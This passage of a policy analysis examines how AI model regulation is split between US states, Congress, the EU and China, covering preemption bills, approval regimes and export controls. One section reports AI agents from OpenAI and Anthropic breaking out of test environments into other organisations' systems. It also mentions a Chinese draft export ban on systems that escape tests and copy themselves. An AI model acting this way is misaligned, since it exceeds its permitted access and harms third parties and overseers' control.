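The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. But the department's own complaint relied on equal protection, so it did not add a federal argument about how far Colorado's law could reach.

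All the parties then asked the court to pause the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed. HR Dive adds that xAI was to return to court within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law. Colorado replaced the statute in May, before the court ruled on the Commerce Clause claim.

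xAI has since sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, but only on free-speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

The Justice Department may bring further cases. In November it announced a "Super Intelligence Task Force" that will absorb its earlier AI task force and coordinate its civil lawsuits, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A suit against one of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois would test disclosure and audit duties, but it would not settle whether a state could refuse to approve a model, because none of those states has claimed that power.

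## Where model rules should sit in a federal system

Congress could settle much of what the courts have left open by overriding state AI laws or expressly permitting them. Since 2025, proposals in Congress have ranged from a ban on nearly all such laws to a bill that covers only a few subjects. The economic case for national rules is strong for approving frontier models, because one state's decision mostly affects people in other states, but much weaker for regulating how a hospital or an employer uses AI.

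### A test for assigning powers

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a test from economics that assigns each task to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decisions. Local officials know local conditions and can try different approaches. A central government does better when companies gain a lot from operating at scale, or when experts are scarce and work best in one place. These factors are matters of degree, so a state's claim to regulate weakens as a market becomes more national but need not disappear.

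States are poorly placed to regulate catastrophic misuse because their rules mostly affect people elsewhere. If Illinois makes a developer fix a model that could help someone design a pathogen, people in the other 49 states get most of the benefit, so Illinois has too little reason to pay for the work. It also has too little reason to avoid delaying a harmless model everywhere, since most of the people harmed by the delay live elsewhere. States also lack the classified hacking tests that the National Security Agency uses. The federal government is much better placed, although its rules also affect people outside its borders because pathogens spread between countries.

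The case for letting states regulate consumer harm depends on the remedy as well as the harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages teenagers in Ohio to hurt themselves. The victims and their families live in Ohio, and the state already has officials who handle consumer complaints. If the company can comply by adding a filter for Ohio users, Ohio also bears most of the cost of its rule. But if the company has to change the model for everyone, much of the cost falls outside Ohio, and the case for state power is weaker.

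Rules for local use are the easiest to place. Whether a school may mark essays with AI, or a police force may use it to write reports, mostly concerns people who can vote out the officials responsible, so a city or school board could make some of these decisions.

By this test, an approval regime for frontier models belongs at the national level, if anywhere. But the government best placed to do a job may not do it. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that states may step in when Congress is deadlocked, perhaps to force it to act. On this point they are closer to Didech than to Frazier.

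### What Congress did about earlier technologies

When Congress has removed state rules, it has usually replaced them with federal ones, and it has rarely taken over a whole policy area. In the late 1980s, for example, several states began considering food-labelling laws. Manufacturers lobbied for a single national rule, while state leaders feared it would be weak. Congress wrote strict labelling rules and let the states enforce them but not change them.

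Car makers took longer to want national rules. They opposed California's first emissions limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for a national standard only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle emissions but let California seek a waiver, and manufacturers found they could live with two standards. AI developers could probably live with two disclosure rules as well, but it would be much harder for them to manage if one government approved a model's release and another prohibited it.

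A federal replacement can also be weaker than the state law it displaces. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, though most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. Companies were worried about more than Vermont, because about half the states had similar measures pending.

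Nuclear power is the closest parallel to an approval regime, because a federal commission licenses reactors. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) notes that courts read federal law as displacing state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, and those motivated by fear of radiation, but not every state law that affects the plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic. A federal licence for an AI model might stop New York from refusing the model as unsafe, but still let the state keep it out of schools because it teaches badly.

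Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, concludes from cases like electricity that nobody can do a good job of dividing authority over a new technology in advance. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress took charge of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock wants Congress to preempt state AI law one narrow category at a time, and only as far as its own rules extend. This approach may be too slow for frontier models, since dividing authority over electricity took half a century.

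In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought conflicting state rules on model development were plausible but had not yet appeared. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, but these are similar enough that the judgement mostly still holds.

### The failed moratorium and the executive order

The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws did not follow most of these precedents. The version that passed the House included automated decisions, so it would have covered hiring software as well as frontier models. As it lost support, its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that apply to technologies generally, and cut its length from ten years to five. They also made it a condition of new federal broadband money. The Senate still rejected it almost unanimously.

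Bullock points out that Congress has removed state rules before without adding federal ones. In 1978 it reduced federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services. But states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. An airline law as broad as the AI moratorium would have overridden those too.

Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. President Trump then signed an executive order in December. A president cannot repeal state laws this way, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify laws the administration considered too burdensome, and put conditions on some broadband grants. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or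 an existing federal statute.

### Two bills from the same sponsors

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that offered states federal duties on developers in exchange for preemption. On 23 July they introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

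| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Very large developer | No such category | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
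| Outside review | A licensed auditor, twice a year, for large developers | A yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed assessor for very large ones |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Held by the commerce secretary |
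| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | New duties on developers in three subjects related to catastrophic risk |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |

Both texts would impose much the same framework and reporting duties as the state frontier laws, but would add the power to write detailed federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks this power would make a real difference. He says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements.

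The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, ten times its current budget. The July bill would create an under secretary for AI security but authorises no comparable funding.

Unlike the June draft, the July definition of a large developer would cover a heavily funded company with modest sales. Neither version would cover a laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing. This is a serious omission if the laboratory's main risk comes from using a powerful model internally.

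Licensed assessors, which both bills call independent verification organisations, would do most of the checking. In the FRONTIER Act, the process for a very large developer works as follows:

1. Commerce licenses an assessor after examining its methods, its staff and its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer gives the assessor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the assessor reports on whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh it.
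4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate.
5. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the corrections, a weakness Bullock also found in the June draft. A developer with a poor assessment could therefore keep releasing models unless it had broken some other rule or the danger was imminent.

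Unlike Ball's private certification, this review would be compulsory, and it would protect the assessor from lawsuits instead of the developer. Victims could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence, a penalty that could be as hard to impose as in Ball's scheme.

The July bill's emergency power is a form of recall. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, which the developer could challenge in court. This is more procedure than Anthropic got in June 2026. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the executive to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June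 order, because Commerce relied partly on rules about foreign military intelligence, and officials could again cite a danger other than imminent catastrophic risk.

Congress had passed neither text by early December, and the FRONTIER Act faced competing bills. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would set up testing before deployment. Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval.

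### What states would lose, and when

The June draft would preempt state regulation from enactment but give developers a year to meet the main federal duties, which are to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Both the preemption and the duties would expire after three years, so the full federal scheme would operate for only about two of the three years in which states could not regulate.

Trahan says in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) that the expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject. It would probably create some pressure, because companies would not want to face state laws again and supporters of oversight would not want to lose the auditors.

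The FRONTIER Act has the same delay for frameworks but no expiry date. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear how this would affect existing state laws. Commerce could argue that the phrase covers any obligation beyond the federal rules, while California could reply that its law is older than the act and so imposes nothing new.

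The FRONTIER Act applies more clearly to state approval regimes. It expressly covers any state requirement to mitigate catastrophic risk by obtaining certification or other approval before release. New York, for example, could not require developers to obtain a certificate before release stating that a model would not help build a biological weapon.

New York might still be able to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as an early version of its RAISE Act would have done. The federal bill covers only disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, and a ban is arguably none of these. The state could not examine a model before release, but its attorney general could sue afterward. It would be odd for Congress to stop states from checking models in advance but still let them ban the same models, so a court might look for a way to read the bill more broadly.

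States could also rely on laws that do not mention AI, since both texts leave those laws in place. Florida's attorney general is already doing so in his case against OpenAI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, expects courts to take years to settle which laws count as generally applicable to AI.

The June draft is harder to apply to approval regimes. It defines development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is what an approval authority would examine. But it exempts state rules on "offering" products that incorporate a model. A New York ban on offering unapproved models to residents could count as a rule on either development or offering.

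### Does a rule regulate the model or the chatbot?

The June draft would make developing a model a federal matter and let states regulate what happens from deployment onwards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Lawyers disagree about how much further it would reach.

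Bullock thinks federal preemption would reach broadly because he expects courts to judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its wording. In a 2012 case, California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. (The challengers in the 2023 pork case, which California won, did not rely on a federal statute.) By the same reasoning, federal law would preempt a state chatbot rule if the company could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

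Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replies in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI model. The draft defines a model as its weights and leaves larger systems to the states, such as chatbots, which also include an interface, instructions and filters. Chilson therefore thinks that, contrary to Bullock's claim, the draft would leave in place Texas's ban on building systems to make child sexual abuse material and most of Colorado's new law on automated decisions. Both agree that states would lose some rules on training data.

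They disagree most sharply about chatbots and children. Bullock says the draft might displace laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, because operators may be able to comply only by changing how a model is trained. Chilson answers that Idaho requires disclosures, protocols for users who mention suicide, and account tools, all of which an operator can provide without changing the model's weights. Applying both readings to three possible rules shows how much depends on the wording.

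| What a state requires | Bullock's reading | Chilson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a crisis line's number when a user mentions suicide | Survives, since retraining is unnecessary | Survives |
| The chatbot is incapable of encouraging a child to self-harm | Falls if only retraining could achieve this | Probably survives, since the rule is about a chatbot |
| The developer trains the model to refuse such requests | Falls | Falls |

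Chilson has the better argument about Idaho, where his reading fits the definitions more closely, but Bullock is more convincing on the middle row. A filter can block most harmful replies without making the model incapable of producing them, so a company that took the rule literally would have to retrain the model. Chilson doubts that a court would say such a rule "specifically" regulates model development, but he accepts that Bullock may be right about how courts treat evasion. His main reply is that very few state laws have this effect.

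*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further than Bullock, arguing that developers can comply with child-safety rules of this kind only by training the model differently. That is too strong, because a filter could satisfy some of these rules. If a rule requires the model to be incapable of producing harmful replies, even retraining may not be enough, since no developer can guarantee that a retrained model will never produce one. A state would do better to require reasonable measures to prevent such replies. That requirement would also be safer from preemption.

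Even on Chilson's reading, the draft is broader than he suggests. He stresses that only a few companies train frontier models, but the preemption clause covers "any artificial intelligence model", and the draft counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. A small firm that trained its own model to screen job applicants would be protected from state rules on that training, while the federal safety duties would apply only to much larger companies. Under Bullock's principle that preemption should extend no further than the federal rules, states could still regulate that firm's training.

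The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this dispute. It lists the subjects that states could no longer regulate, all tied to catastrophic risk, and expressly lets states keep laws that protect minors from AI systems. Listing subjects leaves some gaps, such as the possible ban on release, but courts would not have to decide whether each chatbot rule is in effect a training rule.

### How much state law is about models?

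The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, surveyed state AI bills and summarised the results in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a post on its blog, Truth on the Market. It reports that roughly three-quarters of the bills focused on how people use AI rather than how developers build models, and concludes that most state bills could survive a federal law limited to models.

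The survey supports Chilson's view that preemption aimed at models would spare most state legislation. But it also includes a warning that supports Bullock's argument. A fraud law that looks like a rule on use may still force model developers to change how they build their models if it makes them share liability for every fraud their customers commit. So a bill's label does not settle how a court would classify it.

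The number of bills is also a poor measure of their importance, since most never pass. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' AI work, of which about 20 became law or cleared their legislature. One law on frontier models can matter more to a developer than dozens of laws on political advertisements. Still, earlier figures are consistent with the survey. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 state AI laws passed in 2024, including 22 states' bans on using AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado's law put significant duties on development.

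### The European division

The EU shares supervision with its member states more than it shares the power to make rules. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. France, unlike Colorado, cannot write a separate set of rules for hiring software, although the act lets countries give workers more protection.

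Under the act, the Commission's AI Office can also supervise a system built on a model if the same company provides both. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information.

The second arrangement would address one of ARI's better objections to separating models from uses. A state that suspects a hiring tool of discrimination may need records that only the model's developer has. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general would receive reports on catastrophic risk, but the Act has no similar procedure for ordinary discrimination or consumer harm cases. Congress could add one without letting states regulate training.

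The EU provides only limited evidence of how well such a division works, because the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models only since August 2026 and member states never had strong model laws to give up. The EU does show that legislators can assign models and uses to different authorities while recognizing that the two sometimes overlap.

### Four ways to divide the work

Congress has at least four options for model-level rules.

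| Design | Example | Who may be stricter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules only | Airline rates and routes since 1978 | Nobody | No backup if federal officials do nothing |
| A federal minimum | A federal safety law that lets states add duties | Any state | A strict state can affect the whole country |
| Federal rules with state enforcement | Food labels, and both Obernolte–Trahan texts | Nobody, but states can sue | States cannot repair a weak rule |
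| State rules that yield to a federal standard | The federal-standard clauses in California, New York and Illinois | States, where no federal standard qualifies | States decide whether a standard qualifies |

Federal rules alone would give developers the most certainty, but they would also leave the public dependent on one administration's willingness to enforce them. The unpublished review framework and the informal requests of 2026 are reasons to be cautious about that dependence.

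State enforcement provides some protection, though it would help more when the federal government ignored a violation than when it handled one badly. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for the federal penalties. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, and it would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's case too.

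A federal minimum works well for disclosure. If New York wanted a more detailed safety report than the federal government did, the developer would spend a little more, and people in every state could read the report. ARI's president, Brad Carson, complains with some justification that the June draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a maximum.

A federal minimum that states can exceed works badly for model approval. If New York could refuse a model that the federal government had approved, its refusal would barely protect its own residents from catastrophe but could heavily burden people elsewhere, especially if the developer wanted to release open weights.

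Congress could therefore reserve to the federal government the power to refuse approval to a model because of catastrophic risk, while letting states require more disclosure and enforce the federal rules. The two Obernolte–Trahan texts would instead displace state disclosure rules, which burden other states least, and neither would create a federal approval regime.

State rules that yield to a federal standard are the best stopgap because they give the public some protection while Congress debates. They would work less well permanently, since each state could judge the federal standard differently. A preemption law could preserve their main advantage, continued protection, by keeping state duties in force until the corresponding federal duties begin, so that there is no gap during which neither government can require developers to have a safety framework.

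## When two countries reach different decisions on the same model

If two countries disagree about a model, both decisions stand, because no authority above them can settle the dispute as Congress can settle one between New York and California. Each decision binds only the companies and activities that the country's law covers. The EU, China and the United States also regulate different events in a model's lifecycle, so they may not be deciding the same question.

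### What brings a model under each country's law

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, free or for payment. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

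China's approval rules cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not those that build a model for internal use or sell it only abroad.

The United States has no federal statute on offering a model to the public, so its strongest power comes from export law. A January 2025 rule would have controlled some model weights, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the government rescinded it in May 2025. Without a general rule, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by individual letter in June 2026.

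| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law | Placing a model on the EU market | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Exporting controlled technology, or sharing it with a foreigner |
| Permission needed first | No | Yes, for nearly all public chatbots | Only if an export rule or letter requires a licence |
| Main gap | Research and testing before release | Internal use, and services offered only abroad | Weights that anyone can already download |

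A Californian company could therefore satisfy all three governments by keeping a dangerous model in its own laboratory, as long as no foreigner had access to it.

### How a company gets permission in China

China has required permission for public generative AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The measures call the procedure a "filing", but a company may not open a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has accepted the filing. It works like this:

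1. The developer, or a firm it hires, assesses the service against a national standard.
2. The developer sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its user terms, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves through a test account.
4. The national office reviews the application and may ask for changes.
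5. If the regulator accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and filing number, which the company must display.

A company that builds a product on a model with an accepted filing usually needs only to register with the provincial office.

Under the 2024 version of the standard, assessors check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also ask the model 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

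China's regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. So a government can require permission without stopping its AI industry. But the standard mostly covers what a chatbot says, such as political content, discrimination and false information. Officials can check that with lists of questions much more easily than they can find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so China's numbers are weak evidence that an authority could review frontier models for catastrophic risk at a similar pace.

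### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it can demand information, evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, and then require changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider offers commitments to fix the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

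The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

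Before August, the Commission could get access to a model only if its developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not given access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now demand access, but its AI Office has limited staff for the work. Fewer than a third of them work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

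### Does EU law reach tests before release?

The first serious dispute over these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems because a configuration error had left an internet connection open. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

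The companies have a strong defence because the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts the exemption for testing but says the rules begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, though some lawyers disagree.

The text gives little support to the official's reading, because an escaped model has not been offered to anybody. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which is a poor fit for an accidental break-in.

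The Commission has better arguments. If an agent ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe, the test came after release. Some duties also begin early, such as the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. Lexis+ points out that the Commission's guidance ties several duties to the development stage. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar theory, that the escapes were a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

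Internal use complicates matters further. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act can cover a model once a company builds it into a system and uses that system internally, but not earlier experiments. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, sees some remaining uncertainty for general-purpose models. A company that used the system only in San Francisco could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

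Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is probably too broad for a new model still in testing. The Commission can order a released model off the European market, but it may not be able to demand safer testing of the next one.

### What developers do when the rules differ

Developers have often released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere.

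| Product | First public release | EU release | Gap | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude app | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 308 days | None in detail |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | EU competition law |
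| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | None in detail |

Regulation explains only part of these gaps, since companies also release products in stages because they lack servers, staff or translations. None of the delays followed a refusal under the AI Act, and where the companies named a law, it was a privacy or competition law. For example, Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence months before iPhone owners because the competition rules applied to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's.

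Meta has both withheld a model from the EU and removed features from a product it released there. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2 under a licence that did not allow people or companies based in the EU to use the versions that process images. They could use the text-only versions, and European consumers could still use products that other companies built with the image models. When Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch, it offered only text conversations at first.

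A developer can also follow the strictest rule everywhere. OpenAI did this in part after Italy's privacy regulator made it suspend ChatGPT there for four weeks in the spring of 2023. It gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. But it asked only users in Italy to confirm their age when the service returned, and it offered its new objection form to people in Europe.

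### When a European rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. She expects it when the EU market is too valuable to leave, regulators are able and willing to set strict rules, customers cannot easily move out of the regulators' reach, and keeping a separate product for Europe would be impractical or too expensive.

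The last condition varies most between AI rules. A developer has one set of training data and usually one safety team, so it would gain little from writing a second risk assessment for Americans. Rules on documents, security and testing should therefore spread. The training-data summaries the EU requires are public everywhere once posted. Rules on pretraining could spread too, because a second training run is so expensive, although a developer might prefer to leave Europe if the rule made the model noticeably worse.

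The effect should be weak for filters, age checks and individual features, which developers can easily vary by country. It should also be weak if another large market demands the opposite. A single version of a model can't give both the answers that Chinese officials require about Taiwan and the ones a European customer expects, so developers have good reason to offer separate versions.

A refusal is less likely than a required change to affect the model sold in other countries. If the Commission tells a developer to fix a flaw, the developer may well fix it for everyone, as Anthropic apparently did with the filter it added after the American order. If the Commission only refuses approval, the developer has no fix to apply elsewhere and can sell the same model in the rest of the world while it waits.

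### What a refusal leaves out

Italy has tried to block two chatbots, and neither attempt was fully effective. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after ChatGPT's suspension. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing blocks rose. Output on a code-sharing website is a rough measure of productivity, but the quick recovery suggests that many people found another way to work.

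In January 2025 the Italian regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The Chinese company had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still run it themselves or use it through other hosts.

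A European refusal also can't prevent attacks from abroad. To prevent those, the Commission would need other governments to refuse the model too, or would have to persuade the developer to change it everywhere.

A government can approve a model but cannot make a foreign company supply it. When the American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, European users lost access, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, but it had no power to restore the service.

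The country where a developer works has the stronger position, because it can stop weights from leaving before anyone abroad has a copy.

### China's plan to license exports

China may soon use that position. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban some exports completely. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include models trained on the most sensitive state data and systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying themselves.

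Companies could export other models with a licence. ChinaTalk says a company would need one to export the weights or private code of a large model that meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, by Epoch AI's estimates, but four had reached the size threshold. The top-ten test could cover many more, because the draft does not specify whose ranking would be used.

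*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the ministry said the restrictions would not cover access to certain services through websites, apps and APIs, so foreigners could still use the models online. But installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the government might license this automatically if the Chinese provider owned the computers.

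China's approach is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off foreigners' use of hosted models. It would protect trade secrets reasonably well, since online users never receive the weights. It would do less to prevent misuse, which the ministry also gives as a reason, because a criminal may need only the model's answers.

Weights that are already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Colville asks whether this would be extra paperwork or a new means of control. If officials approved every application, little would change for a programmer in Brazil. But a government that issues licences can also delay or refuse them. According to ChinaTalk, the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

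The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company could need one approval to offer a chatbot at home and another to send its weights abroad. The domestic review would mostly cover the model's outputs, while the export review would mostly cover what China would lose or risk by sharing the model. The Commission would learn little from either review about whether the model was safe for Europeans.

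### How aviation authorities accept each other's certificates

Countries could avoid some conflicting decisions through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's approval in place of its own. The usual model is aviation, where the 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness for individual aircraft if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Without this rule, an airliner might need a new inspection in every country where it landed.

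Under an aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States that took effect in 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's country does the main examination of a new design, and the other authority validates the result. For simple changes, the second authority relies on the first's work, but it can look more closely at new technology, unusual designs or points on which the two sets of rules differ. Officials from each side also check that the other side's authority remains competent.

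Mutual recognition of aircraft approvals depends on detailed standards that are already similar, decades of shared experience, and access to each other's findings. It also depends on trust, which the Boeing 737 MAX damaged. After two crashes, the American authority cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but its European counterpart did its own review and waited until the following January. China did not set out the changes it required until December 2021. Even in the best-developed system of recognition, authorities kept the right to disagree when the danger was serious.

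Medicines are a more modest example. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have generally accepted each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people, but they still decide separately whether to approve each drug.

### Are AI testers ready for this?

AI testing bodies have begun to work together, but mostly on methods. Belfield hoped in 2024 that a network of government AI institutes, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, would grow into the international agency he proposed. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Members of the network also piloted joint tests of an open model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

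These exercises gave the institutes practice in comparing results, but no country agreed to accept another's decision. Most of the institutes could not have made such a decision, because they had no power to approve or refuse a model. CSIS reports that the US testing centre now has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but those agreements are with companies rather than other governments. Europe had no access to Mythos while Britain was testing it, which suggests that even friendly governments do not routinely share models.

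Recognition would also require a shared view of what counts as safe, but the EU and the American states do not cover the same risks, and there is no agreed figure for how much help with a cyberattack is too much. One authority would also find it hard to know whether a company abroad was still running the version that another had approved. Ansari thinks no country can build shared certification and mutual recognition alone, and finds that none of the 20 methods for controlling models in use is adequate against a capable government that wants to cheat.

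The arrangement for medicine factories therefore looks more realistic than the one for aircraft. Authorities in two friendly countries could agree on a few tests for dangerous capabilities, run them on weights with the same digital fingerprint, and accept each other's results while making separate decisions. The developer would repeat fewer tests, and each authority could concentrate on local languages, filters and laws. Britain and the United States could probably begin with this. China and the United States would struggle to do so, because the tests most worth sharing concern hacking, and sharing the results would give a rival details of what each country's best models can do.
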